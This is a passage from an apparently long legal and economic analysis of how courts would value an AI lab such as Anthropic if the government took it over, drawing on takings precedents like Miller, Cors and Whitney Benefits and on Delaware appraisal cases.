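The court rejected Energy Capital's argument that risk should no longer matter once a judge had found its profits reasonably certain, because a venture with a 95% chance of earning $1 million is worth more than one with a 90% chance. It also considered which risks the forecast already covered. The trial judge had allowed for people who would refuse to take part but not for borrowers who would default, so the discount rate still had to account for defaults. An AI expert could likewise put the chance of AGI in the forecast and use the discount rate only for risks the forecast leaves out.

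The case involved a broken contract, and contract damages aim to give the company what it would have earned from the deal. Just compensation is normally what a buyer would have paid, so a judge in a takings case would have to ask which discount rate buyers were using. Still, the Federal Circuit treated the rate as a question of fact and would probably do so again.

### Coal that nobody mined

Courts have also used discounted cash flow in a takings case about a business that did not exist yet. Whitney Benefits, a Wyoming charity, owned coal under 1,327 acres along the Tongue River and had leased it to a mining company. Congress banned surface mining under farmed river valleys, including theirs, in August 1977, before the mine had opened. The owners sued for $300 million. The government replied that the coal was worthless and that any valuation of an unopened mine was too speculative.

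The US Claims Court (1989) found that the ban had taken the coal, and priced it using a mining plan by the owners' consultants, the Boyd Company. Chief Judge Loren Smith checked the plan's inputs one at a time. Boyd assumed the mine would sell 4 million tons a year, but Smith found a market for only 2.5 million. He kept Boyd's price of about $13 a ton, although the government said coal from the site would have sold for $10.50 at most. He deducted $2 million because a buyer would have expected to fill in the pits after mining.

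The government wanted a discount rate of 12.5% instead of Boyd's 10%, to reflect the risks of a new mine. That change would cut the present value of money due in ten years by about 20%. But the Interior Department used 10% itself, and its appraisal guide advised against raising the rate for risk because the choice of premium was so subjective. Smith kept the 10% and accepted Boyd's separate allowance for delays and other problems, which took 11% off the total. He valued the coal in the mining plan at $45.2 million, and other coal on the site brought the award to $60.3 million, a fifth of what the owners had asked for.

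The government appealed to the Federal Circuit and lost in *Whitney Benefits, Inc. and Peter Kiewit Sons' Co. v. the United States* (1991). The court applied the *Olson* test to the events the valuation relied on and found each reasonably probable. AI owners would like that result, but a 10% chance of AGI might fail the same test.

The coal was also much easier to price than AGI would be. A neighbouring mine sold coal of the same quality, trade papers published prices, and power stations had signed long contracts. The trial judge stressed that he was valuing coal in the ground, not profits that depended on the owner's management skill. An AI company's profits depend heavily on its staff, so its owners would first need to persuade the court that the government had taken the business itself, as the laundry company did in *Kimball*.

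### What Anthropic's accounts would supply

An expert valuing an AI company would begin with its recent accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Webull's *Anthropic's IPO*, and Fortune (2026) reported $11.5 billion for the second. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third, 45% more than in the second.

Forecasts based on so short a record vary widely with the growth rate they assume. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter for two years, Anthropic would take in about $328 billion in the third quarter of 2028. At 10% a quarter, it would take in $36 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reported that the company expected $190 billion to $200 billion for the whole of 2028, which implies growth of about 15% a quarter, below its recent rate.

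Profit is harder to measure. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%, or about $1.8 billion of profit. Under ordinary accounting rules, Anthropic had an operating loss of about $567 million in the same quarter. Adjusted figures usually leave out the cost of shares given to employees, which probably explains much of the gap. The government's expert should count that pay as a cost, because each new share reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company.

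Anthropic's net loss also makes the company look far worse than it is. The research firm Sacra puts the loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion, but $94 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, so the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's share price rose, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

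A discounted cash flow analysis excludes that loss because no cash left the business. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The notes do matter at the last step, when the expert divides the company's value among its shares, because they convert into shares.

The share count used in that last step can change the answer a lot. FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) puts the company's market value at the end of its first day of trading at $1.28 trillion. Multiplying the closing price of $97.17 by the 18 billion shares implied by the offering valuation gives $1.75 trillion. The lower figure probably isn't fully diluted, and it may also leave out some classes of stock. If an expert valued the whole company at $1.5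 trillion, each share would be worth $83 using 18 billion shares and about $114 using the smaller count implied by the $1.28 trillion figure.

Computing is the largest cost to forecast. Webull reports that Anthropic spent 71 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. Anthropic has also made computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, though some reports put the total nearer $900 billion. If it paid $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay $80 billion a year, which is more than its annual revenue of about $67 billion at the third-quarter pace.

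An expert who has included those payments in the yearly forecasts must not subtract the $800 billion again as a debt. Ten yearly payments of $80 billion, discounted at 10%, are worth about $490 billion today, so counting them twice would cost the owners up to a third of the company's offering value. The commitments still make the company riskier, because Anthropic may have to pay for the computers even if revenue disappoints.

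### What a buyer has to believe

The research firm PitchBook (2026) published a valuation of Anthropic before the company made its accounts public. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%, to justify the $965 billion valuation at which it had sold shares in May.

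Revenue would have to grow to between five and seven times its third-quarter pace, or by 50% to 60% a year. That would be extraordinary for most companies, but Anthropic has grown much faster so far. The assumption about the margin may be weaker. PitchBook estimated that if the margin stayed below 35%, the company would lose 70% to 81% of its value, leaving about $180 billion to $290 billion.

Some of PitchBook's other assumptions have since proved wrong. PitchBook scored Anthropic on its revenue per dollar of capital, and assumed the company had put all $126.8 billion of that capital to use. The filing later showed that Anthropic still had most of its cash. A court should be wary of any valuation from before October 2026, including those that favor the owners.

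Suppose that Anthropic had revenue of $400 billion in 2031 and kept a quarter of it, $100 billion, as cash. If that cash then grew by 4% a year, the business would be worth $1.67 trillion at the end of 2030 at a discount rate of 10%, and $1.14 trillion today, four years earlier. At a discount rate of 12%, it would be worth $0.79 trillion today, which is 30% less, and reasonable experts could easily disagree about the rate by those two percentage points.

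This calculation leaves out cash the company earns before 2031, but that might not add much, because a fast-growing company spends most of what it earns on growth. Nearly all the value comes from 2031 and later, which nobody can forecast well.

Banks often avoid long forecasts by comparing a company with publicly traded ones. Reuters reported that Wall Street was pricing Anthropic on its projected revenue for 2028, further ahead than usual. The offering valuation of $1.5 trillion is about eight times that revenue. In the version of the Reuters story on Euronext, the comparison companies include the software company Palantir, which traded at 53 times its expected revenue for 2026, and SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare, which traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic's offering price was about 42 times its revenue over the past twelve months, which looks ordinary beside those multiples.

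But this method only reuses other investors' forecasts. Palantir's share price reflects hopes about AI too, and if those hopes are too high, the comparison will overvalue Anthropic. The companies also have different costs, and a dollar of revenue is worth less to shareholders if 56 cents of it is spent on computing.

Competition could also keep Anthropic from meeting these forecasts. ION Analytics describes a future in which most businesses switch to cheaper models, and Anthropic fights a price war with Google and OpenAI over the few customers who still need the best models. Revenue of $200 billion in 2028 would then be unrealistic, and Anthropic would still have to spend heavily on training. Its margin could fall below PitchBook's 35% even if it had the best model in the world.

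### Money after AGI

AGI could also change the value of money, which an ordinary business forecast doesn't have to consider. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. In work first published in 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that an approaching AGI should raise long-term rates whether people expect it to make them rich or to kill them, because people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save.

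A standard formula in economics describes the first effect:

i = ρ + θG

In the formula i = ρ + θG, i is the interest rate on a safe loan after inflation, and ρ measures people's impatience to have money now rather than later. G is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A safe promise of $20 trillion in ten years would be worth $14.9 trillion today at the first rate and $7.0 trillion at the second, before any discount for risk.

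The owners' expert therefore can't assume that AGI will transform the economy and then discount its profits as if the economy will grow as usual. The correction may be modest if growth speeds up only near the end of the ten years. For AI shares, the correction could also lower the discount rate. The economist Andrew Chen argued in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that investors may pay extra for AI stocks as insurance, because the shares would do well if AI made the investors' other income, such as wages, collapse.

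Evidence from bond markets on how AGI will affect interest rates is inconclusive. In a 2025 paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, although in the simple theory news of faster progress should raise them. Investors may have taken the releases as a sign that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a court would do better to use the interest rates on the valuation date than to predict how AGI will change them.

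OpenAI's old operating agreement advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what role money would play in a world with AGI. OpenAI replaced that corporate structure in October 2025, but the government could still quote the warning as a reason to pay less for distant profits. However, investors who read it kept buying shares at higher and higher prices. At most, the warning suggests that some of them discounted those profits when deciding what to pay.

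Anthropic gave investors a grimmer warning in its S-1, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The government might therefore want to reduce the $7.7 trillion by up to a quarter, to as little as $5.8 trillion.

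That deduction would probably be too large. Extinction would also destroy the value of everything else a buyer could own, so fear of it gives the buyer little reason to prefer other shares to Anthropic's. That fear might make people save less, but interest rates should already reflect this, so a separate deduction would count it twice.

A disaster that ruined the company but not the economy would be different. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 5% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so a buyer would deduct only about $50 billion, or 5% of the company's value. The public would bear most of the rest. The government could fairly object to this, but buyers would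 have paid for shares that came with limited liability.

### A model against a market price

If an AI company's shares already trade, a court may prefer to rely on their market price instead of a discounted cash flow. The Delaware courts have the most experience with this choice. When a company agrees to a merger, shareholders who think the price is too low can ask a Delaware court to decide the "fair value" of their shares. Delaware defines fair value slightly differently from fair market value, and its rulings would not bind a federal court in a takings case. But its judges value whole companies and have heard many experts disagree about what a company is worth.

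In 2013 the computer maker Dell agreed to sell itself to its founder, Michael Dell, and an investment firm for $13.75 a share. Some shareholders objected, and both sides hired respected experts who used discounted cash flow. The shareholders' expert valued the company at $28.61 a share and the company's expert at $12.68, a difference of about $28 billion for the whole company. The trial judge distrusted the market price, built his own model from parts of both experts' models, and reached $17.62.

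The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in 2017. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar Glob. Event Driven Master Fund Ltd*, the court held that both the share price and the deal price deserved "heavy, if not dispositive, weight". It also warned judges to be careful about relying on rival experts' models. Dell was a large, established business with years of accounts, so two experts valuing AGI profits could easily end up further apart than the experts in Dell did.

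Two years later, the same court chose between two market prices for the network company Aruba, which Hewlett-Packard had bought in 2015 for $24.67 a share. The fund Verition, a shareholder, asked for $32.57, according to the law firm McCarter & English. The trial judge awarded $17.13, the average share price over the 30 days before news of the deal came out. The Delaware Supreme Court raised this to $19.10, the deal price minus the savings from combining the two companies, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Deal Price Minus Synergies As Fair Value* (2019).

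Dechert's *Delaware Appraisal Litigation* explains that the deal price could be better evidence of a company's value than the share price, because a buyer of the whole company may learn important facts that ordinary investors don't have. If Anthropic, for example, had a much stronger unreleased model in testing on the day of the taking, its share price might not reflect it, and the owners would want to show the court what an informed buyer would have discovered. The government might use the same argument about a failed training run.

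A taking usually involves no negotiated deal, so a court following Delaware's approach would start from Anthropic's share price and use a valuation model mainly as a check. An AI unit inside Google or Meta has no share price of its own, so the court would have to rely much more on the model, and the judge would face a gap between the experts' valuations like the one in *Dell*.

### An unbuilt mine in Pakistan

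International tribunals have disagreed about whether to use discounted cash flow for businesses that have never operated. In 1992 the World Bank published guidelines on how governments should treat foreign investors, including how much to pay when taking their property. The guidelines recommend discounted cash flow for a business with a proven record of profits. For a business that has shown it cannot make a profit, they suggest what its assets would sell for in liquidation. For other assets, they suggest replacement cost or book value. The guidelines are not binding, but tribunals have often followed their reasoning. In Metalclad v. Mexico (2000), for example, a tribunal refused to forecast the profits of a landfill that had never opened, and awarded about $16.7 million based mainly on what the investor had spent.

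Tethyan Copper, a joint venture of two mining companies, did far better. It had found a huge deposit of copper and gold at Reko Diq in Pakistan and invested over $220 million by the time the authorities refused it a mining lease in 2011, according to Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019). It had not built the mine. The tribunal found that Pakistan had broken an investment treaty with Australia. IISD (2019), a research institute, reports that officials including the president and prime minister had given the company assurances, and that Pakistan had been planning its own mine.

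In 2019 the tribunal awarded Tethyan $4.087 billion, plus $1.753 billion of interest, according to its lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton (2019). According to the law firm Allens (2019), the main sum was the project's fair market value on the date of the refusal, and Tethyan had reportedly claimed $11.43 billion. The award before interest was more than 18 times what the company had invested. Under the World Bank guidelines, Tethyan could have expected an award much closer to its costs.

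The tribunal used a version of discounted cash flow (DCF) that Brattle's *Valuation of copper-gold mining project* calls "modern DCF". Brattle's consultants worked on the model for Tethyan's side. An ordinary DCF model discounts the whole forecast at one rate for both delay and risk. The modern version adjusts for risk inside the forecast, for example by lowering the expected price of copper to allow for price swings, and then discounts at a lower rate for the delay. It can also include the value of being able to change plans, such as expanding the mine if prices rise. Separating risk from delay follows the same principle as the first method in *Energy Capital* and makes it easier to see whether an expert has counted a risk twice.

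AI owners would like a court to value AGI profits this way. A lab can expand if its research succeeds and cut spending if it fails, and a model that assumes one fixed plan leaves out that flexibility. But the method worked for Tethyan because geologists had measured the ore, and copper and gold trade every day at prices that show how investors value their risks. Nobody has measured the profits from AGI, and investors can't buy them separately from the companies that hope to earn them. An expert could use the same formulas but would have to make up many of the numbers.

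The guidelines would also be awkward for both sides in Anthropic's case. The company has billions of dollars in revenue and loyal customers, so it is very different from an unopened landfill, but it has no long record of profits. A start-up with a promising research plan and no product would be much closer to Tethyan, except that Tethyan had a copper deposit. In a US court, the start-up's owners would do better to rely on what investors had recently paid for its shares than on a forecast.

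## Must the government pay for value that its own AI programme created?

Suppose the government announces a national programme to build AGI, and investors bid up the shares of the lab they expect it to take over. If the government then takes that lab, the owners will ask for the new price, and the government will object that it would be paying for the effect of its own announcement. Under the scope-of-the-project rule, courts award an owner nothing for value that the government's project added to property probably within its scope.

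### Boomtown

The rule takes its modern form from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1943), a dispute over brush land in northern California. In 1932 Californians voted for a large Central Valley water project, which the federal government later adopted. The project's dam at Shasta would flood part of the Central Pacific Railroad, so about 30 miles of track had to move. By March 1936 surveyors had marked out alternative routes with a stake every 100 feet, and one route crossed the land in the case.

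The government committed itself in stages. The Army's chief engineer recommended a federal contribution of $12 million in 1934, Congress authorized it in 1935, and the president approved construction that December. Congress voted another $16.9 million in 1936 and $12.5 million in 1937. It authorized the project again on 26 August 1937.

Meanwhile, buyers were dividing the brush land into building plots. A settlement called Boomtown grew up there, and by December 1938 it had homes and businesses. Two of the owners in the case were realtors who hoped to develop the area. On 14 December 1938 the government filed to take a strip across the owners' land for the new track.

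The owners wanted the full market value on that day. The trial judge told the jury to leave out any increase after 26 August 1937 that came from the project's authorization. Three co-owners had already received $850 each from the government's estimate of what it owed. The jury awarded them less, and the judge ordered them to pay back the difference. An appeals court reversed him, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his rulings.

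Justice Owen Roberts agreed with the owners that courts value property as of the day of the taking. But he wrote that some things that raise a market price "must in fairness be eliminated". If everyone knew that the railway would probably cross a plot, a buyer would pay extra for it only as a bet on how much the government would have to pay, not to live or trade there.

A rule that always followed the market price would also be circular. If buyers expected an award of $200 an acre, they would pay nearly $200, and the owners would then offer those sales as proof that the land was worth $200. The same would happen if buyers expected $500.

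### The test and its other half

The government can leave an increase out of the price if it shows three things:

1. It had a project that required taking property.
2. It had become committed to that project by a particular day, the commitment date.
3. From that day, the property was probably within the project's scope.

The court then excludes any increase after the commitment date that the project caused. Increases from other causes stay in.

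If property was outside the project's original scope, however, Roberts wrote that the government must pay its increased value. For example, if the government builds a reservoir and the farm next door becomes valuable lakeside land, the farmer may sell at the lakeside price, and the government must pay that price if it later decides it needs the farm too.

Congress has written a similar rule for "real property", which means land and buildings. The statute, quoted in *Scope of project rule and its effects* (2006), requires agencies to disregard "any decrease or increase" in value that a public improvement caused before the valuation date. It doesn't cover an AI company's shares or models, so a court would have to rely on the constitutional rule, or on whatever Congress wrote into the Act that authorized the takeover.

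In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how definite the early plans must be. The government had taken more than 250 acres from a Kentucky couple for a reservoir, including 78 acres for recreation areas beside the water. A planning document of July 1958 mentioned recreation areas but apparently not their locations, and construction began in January 1959. A document of June 1959 still did not mention the couple's 78 acres, but one approved that October did. The couple would receive the value of those acres as farmland if they were within the original scope, or their much higher value as lakeside property if they were not.

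Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the original plans need not name the land, as long as it "became evident that land so situated would probably be needed" during planning or original construction. The Court also held that a judge decides whether property was in scope, and the jury then sets the price within the limits the judge has laid down. Justice William O. Douglas dissented because he thought that scope often decides the price, so the judge would be taking over most of the jury's job. For an AI company, one judge's ruling on scope could change the award by hundreds of billions of dollars.

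Stewart's wording does not address a project that comes to need a particular property only years after it begins. In *Merced Irrigation District v. Woolstenhulme* (1971), California's supreme court held that owners in this situation keep the increase in value that the project caused before the taking of their land became probable. A federal court would not have to follow that decision, but its rule would suit an AGI programme that started with research grants and only gradually came to need a whole company.

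### A tugboat in wartime

Shares and AI models are not land, but a case about a worn-out tugboat extended the rule beyond land. In March 1942 the Coast Guard sold the tug, built in 1895, to a man named Cors for $2,875. He spent another $5,699.78 on repairs and did much of the work himself. That October the government requisitioned the tug to heat fuel oil for the Navy.

The government offered Cors $9,000 for his tug, and he asked for $20,000. The Court of Claims found that the tug's market value was $15,500, including a $5,000 increase caused jointly by busier wartime shipping and the government's need for vessels. The government wanted to deduct the whole $5,000. The wartime statute barred payment for any increase due to "the causes necessitating the taking", but the court awarded him the full market value.

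In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four. Douglas, this time writing for the majority, treated *Miller* as one example of a wider principle that owners should not receive an increase in value that comes from the government's special or extraordinary demand for their property. He called it "a hold-up value, not a fair market value". The deduction covers increases caused by the government's need for that type of ship, its earlier taking of similar ships, or a probable future taking.

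Douglas also limited the deduction. Wartime demand for cargo ships might indirectly raise the price of rowboats, but if the government takes a rowboat, the court should deduct only the effect of the government's activity in the rowboat market. The Court sent the case back for better findings on tugs.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, in dissent, thought it impossible to isolate the government's effect on the price. He accepted that buyers sometimes gamble on a generous award, but nobody had expected the government to requisition a tug that it had just sold. The remaining cause was a shortage, which raises the price for every buyer. If a private towing company had bought the same tugs, the price of the others would have risen just as much. The government's effect was also mixed with the effects of wages, inflation and a dozen other wartime pressures, and Frankfurter did not want to send the lower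 court out on "so murky a sea of speculation".

He turned out to be largely right about this tug. In 1951 the Court of Claims heard evidence that New York Harbor had 525 tugs, of which 80 could do the same work as Cors's. The government had acquired 41 of the 525 and only four of the 80. The court could not determine how much the government's need had raised the price, but thought the amount was negligible. It awarded Cors the same $15,500 as before, plus compensation for the delay.

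The government also argued that federal war spending had largely caused the boom in harbor traffic, so the owners should not profit from the boom either. The court disagreed. Thousands of businesses had gained from the war, and Cors could keep his share of a general improvement in trade even though the government had caused much of it.

An AGI programme could have both effects. If federal agencies bought more AI services of every kind, the value of many companies would rise, and a court following the 1951 decision would probably leave that increase in the price. If investors bid up the price of one lab because the programme could not succeed without it, a court following Douglas would exclude that increase.

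### When would the government be committed?

An AGI programme might begin with a speech, continue with an executive order, and reach Congress a year later. A lab's shares could rise at each step, so the choice of valuation date would make a large difference to the compensation.

*Miller* suggests a late cutoff for excluding value the project created. By August 1937 the president had approved construction and Congress had voted tens of millions of dollars, yet the Court treated that month's Act as the "final and definite authorization". The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the government had asked to exclude only increases after that Act, so the Court never had to decide whether presidential approval in 1935 would have been enough.

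The closest precedent for a national technology programme is the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. 2,353.28 Acres of Land* (1969), about the launch site for the Apollo moon missions. In May 1961, President Kennedy called for a moon landing. On 24 August, the government filed to take 72,644 acres at Cape Canaveral, Florida. In December 1963, it filed to take another 14,800 acres to the north, including 654 that belonged to an owner named Colton. The trial judge ruled that Colton's land had been within the project's scope since August 1961 and excluded any later increase in its value.

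The appeals court reversed him. Colton's land lay five and a half miles beyond the original boundary. A week after the first filing, NASA's deputy director had told a Senate committee that the money NASA was requesting would cover all the land it expected to need. NASA expanded its plans in 1962, partly to make room for a military rocket. The court found no government action by August 1961 that would have warned someone buying Colton's land.

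Neither court used Kennedy's speech as the date from which this land fell within the project. Investors cannot tell from a goal such as reaching the moon, or building AGI first, which property the government will take. The court also stressed that Roberts had written of a "known" fact. If officials secretly plan to take a tract, buyers can still pay more for it in good faith. A classified plan to take over an AI lab would therefore not set that date for the lab, even if the government could later prove that it had been fully committed.

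By this standard, nothing the federal government had done by early December 2026 looks like a commitment to take a lab. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, but the recommendation was not binding. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission, which did not involve taking over AI companies. Senator Sanders's bill to take half of AI companies' stock has not become law.

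A future executive order could be enough to show the government's commitment if an existing statute already gave the president the power and the money to take a company. An order that the president had no power to carry out would be weak evidence of commitment. Without such a statute, the owners would cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority.

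Even an Act of Congress may leave doubt about when a project began if Congress has not provided enough money. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. 320.0 Acres of Land* (1979) concerned private land inside Everglades National Park. Congress drew the park's final boundary around it in 1958, but capped spending on the remaining private land at $2 million, or about $24 an acre. Anxious owners wrote to the Interior Department, which replied that it did not know when it would have money and that they were free to sell, use or improve their land in the meantime. Congress did not authorize a realistic sum, $22 million, until 1970. The trial judge nevertheless dated the project from 1958.

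The Fifth Circuit threw out the awards on procedural grounds and also found several errors in how the judge had applied the rule. An Act that authorized the takeover of a trillion-dollar lab but budgeted only $10 billion for it would cause the same dispute. The owners would argue that no sensible investor had taken the Act seriously. The government would argue that the Act had named the lab, and that Congress often starts projects before it knows their full cost.

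The choice of date also matters because investors anticipate events. Suppose a lab would be worth $0.8 trillion without a programme and $1.2 trillion with one. If investors think an Act has an even chance of passing, they will value the lab at $1.0 trillion. When the Act passes, the value rises to $1.2 trillion. A court that used the date of the Act would exclude only $0.2 trillion, although the programme had added $0.4 trillion. The owners would keep the other $0.2 trillion, just as someone who sold a Boomtown plot at a profit in early 1937 would have kept the gain.

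### If the government takes one lab, are its rivals next?

Suppose Congress passes an Act to take over one lab and a rival's value jumps from $0.8 trillion to $1.0 trillion. A year later the government takes the rival too. Leaving other changes aside, whether it owes $0.8 trillion or $1.0 trillion depends mainly on what investors had reason to expect when the Act passed.

If the Act named one lab and officials told Congress they needed no others, the rival is in Colton's position and its owners should keep the increase. If the Act authorized the government to acquire "leading AI developers" without naming them, the rival is more like land near Rock Creek in Washington, DC. In 1890 Congress authorized a park there of up to 2,000 acres, to be chosen from a larger area. In *Shoemaker v. United States* (1893) the Supreme Court refused to count the increase in land value that followed. Roberts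 relied on that decision in *Miller*, reasoning that land the government would probably take was in scope even if the final map might have left it out.

The government would also cite the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. First Pyramid Life Insurance Company of America* (1967). A new reservoir in Arkansas was going to flood the pumps that supplied a town with water, so the town needed a new site on higher ground. Engineers first chose a site on a bluff, but the state's health board rejected it. The town then favored a site across a small valley, and an insurance company bought land on the bluff. The government rejected the second site as too costly to build on, and the town ended up with one about 90 feet from the first. The company wanted to be paid the price of lakeside land for what the government took. The court refused because it was obvious from the start that the pumps would have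 to move, and the bluff was one of the "logical choices".

If an AGI programme plainly needed more computing power and more researchers than one lab had, the two or three largest rivals would be logical choices as well. The Eighth Circuit added that it does not matter who ends up using the property. So the government would still benefit from the rule if it handed the lab to a contractor or a new public corporation.

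But official promises can help an owner claim value that a government project created. *United States v. Eastman*, decided by the federal district court in Oregon in 1981, concerned a couple who had sold part of their ranch for a reservoir in 1970 for $625,000. Government agents had shown them where the final boundary would be and agreed to connect their remaining land to a new road along the shore. The wife testified that they had accepted less than they first asked because they were counting on those benefits. The government later found that soil from the remaining land might muddy the water, so it cancelled the road and took that land too. The judge allowed the couple to seek the lakeside price for it.

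He considered how foreseeable the second taking had been, how much time had passed, and what officials had said about their plans. On the last point, AI shareholders could argue that President Trump told the market not to expect a takeover when he ruled out nationalizing the leading labs in an interview with TIME. That argument would be weaker if the government took only a minority stake, because Trump had left that possibility open.

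*Cors* gives the government a second argument against paying for the rival's extra $0.2 trillion. Douglas would deduct an increase caused by the earlier taking of similar vessels, without requiring the government to show that it would probably take the vessel in question. Read literally, that rule could remove the rival's gain even if the rival had never been within the programme's scope. The decision is in tension with the part of *Miller* that lets neighbors keep their increase.

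One way to reconcile Douglas's reasoning with Frankfurter's is to ask whether the government was running a continuing programme of acquisitions. In wartime it was requisitioning ships one after another and might want any of them next. If it took one AI lab and stopped, the other labs would look more like neighboring land. It also matters why a rival lab's price rose. If the first lab's customers moved to the rival, the rival's profits would have risen whether or not the government ever wanted to take it. Frankfurter's reasoning fits that case better than Douglas's. If the price rose only because investors were guessing how much the government would pay for a second lab, the increase is hold-up value, which both judges would have excluded.

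The government's effect on the market would also be easier to see than it was in New York Harbor. The government had acquired 5% of the tugs of Cors's type, but if there were only five frontier labs, taking one would give it 20% of them.

### Is the rule fair?

The Fifth Circuit complained in the Everglades decision that the test "does little more than restate the problem in difficult cases". It preferred to ask whether a private buyer could have expected to benefit from being near the project "without serious apprehension" that the government would soon take the property. That question is easier to ask a witness, but it still requires a judgment about what people expected. Stewart had already defended the test in *Reynolds*, writing that Roberts had stated it "with admirable clarity" and that any test based on probability takes judgment to apply.

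The more serious objection is that the rule treats similar owners differently. Suppose three labs are each worth $1.0 trillion when Congress authorizes the government to take one of them, and nobody can predict which. The two that stay private will gain government contracts and lose a competitor, so each will be worth $1.3 trillion. The owners of the third will receive $1.0 trillion, and might say that they have lost a two-in-three chance of a $0.3 trillion gain.

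Under the rule, an investor would pay $1.2 trillion for any of the three labs before the choice, which is two-thirds of $1.3 trillion plus one-third of $1.0 trillion. A buyer at that price would lose $0.2 trillion if the government picked that lab and gain $0.1 trillion if it didn't, which is a fair bet for someone who knows the rule. If courts paid the market price instead, investors would have no reason to fear that their lab would be chosen, and the price of each lab would rise to $1.3 trillion. The government would then pay $0.3 trillion more because it had announced a programme.

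In *Givings* (2001), the law professors Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky argued that government actions that make property more valuable deserve as much legal attention as takings, and that the government should sometimes charge the owners who gain. Here, the government would instead collect part of the $0.3 trillion from each of the two lucky labs. That would narrow the difference without letting anybody bid up the price of a takeover, but the government would have to measure the gain at many more companies.

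Other critics think owners should share in what the project creates. In the *Chapman Law Review*, Kowal proposed basing compensation on restitution, the branch of law that makes people give up gains they should not keep. He argued that governments would use eminent domain more carefully if they had to pay the true cost of a taking. For AGI, a payment tied to the government's gain could be enormous, and it would conflict with Justice Holmes's rule that courts measure the owner's loss. It would also reward owners for value that taxpayers had funded.

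Economists have also studied how compensation affects owners' incentives, and Miceli and Segerson (2007) review this work. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro (1984) showed that full compensation can lead owners to build too much on land that the government may soon need. Because they expect to be repaid if the government takes the land, they ignore the risk that the building will be demolished. *Miller* weakens that incentive for anyone who bought a plot in the railway's path hoping to profit from the award.

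An AI programme may face the opposite danger. If Congress announced that it would take a lab in two years, the lab's owners might stop investing in chips and research for fear that a court would attribute any later increase in value to the programme. *Cors* offers them some protection, because Douglas wrote that Cors was plainly entitled to the value his repairs had added. A lab that built a useful $50 billion data centre after the commitment date should be able to claim what a buyer would pay for it.

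The strongest defence of the rule came from Judge Learned Hand, who served on the board that advised the government on payments for ships. At a 1943 hearing, which Frankfurter quoted in a footnote, a lawyer argued that the owners were entitled to the full market price. Hand asked whether a society that foresaw a shortage would then have to seize the goods at once or pay whatever price the shortage produced. That seemed to leave it helpless against "a small group that has control of all of one vital commodity", a description that would also fit a few companies that controlled the only route to AGI. But Hand wasn't sure, and added that the Constitution might protect profits from a shortage.

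### Working out the unaffected price

Once a judge has fixed the commitment date and found that the lab was in scope, experts have to estimate the unaffected price, meaning what the lab would have been worth if nobody had known of the project. The simplest method starts from the last price before commitment and moves it in line with comparable companies:

U = P₀ × (1 + m)

U is the unaffected price, P₀ is the lab's value the day before the commitment date, and m is the percentage change in the value of comparable firms between that day and the taking. Suppose a lab is worth $1.0 trillion the day before the government commits itself. Comparable AI firms then rise by 10%, and the lab is worth $1.4 trillion when the government takes it. The unaffected price is $1.0 trillion × 1.10, or $1.1 trillion, and the court leaves out the other $0.3 trillion. Delaware's courts similarly exclude value that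 arises from a merger itself.

The formula needs some adjustments even in an easy case. Some companies' values move more than their peers'. If the lab's value had usually moved by 1.5% when its peers' moved by 1%, an expert should expect a rise of 15%, which makes the unaffected price $1.15 trillion. The owners should also receive any value added by the lab's own good news, such as $0.1 trillion from the release of an excellent model unrelated to the programme. If the lab sold new shares after the commitment date, the expert should compare share prices, not total valuations.

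The estimate becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose the lab's shares typically drift about 3% a day from those of its peers, in either direction, for reasons nobody can explain. Random drift of about 14% would then be normal over a month of trading, and about 47% over a year. In the example, the final price was 27% above the unaffected price. A gap of that size after a month would be fairly good evidence that the programme had raised the price, but after a year it could easily be chance.

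Experts therefore often look at how the price changed in the day or two after an announcement. If the lab's shares jumped 20% on the day the Act passed and its peers' shares barely moved, the Act almost certainly caused most of the jump. This method works badly if the news came out gradually over months of debate in Congress, because each day's effect would be too small to tell apart from ordinary price changes.

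### When the programme moves every comparable firm

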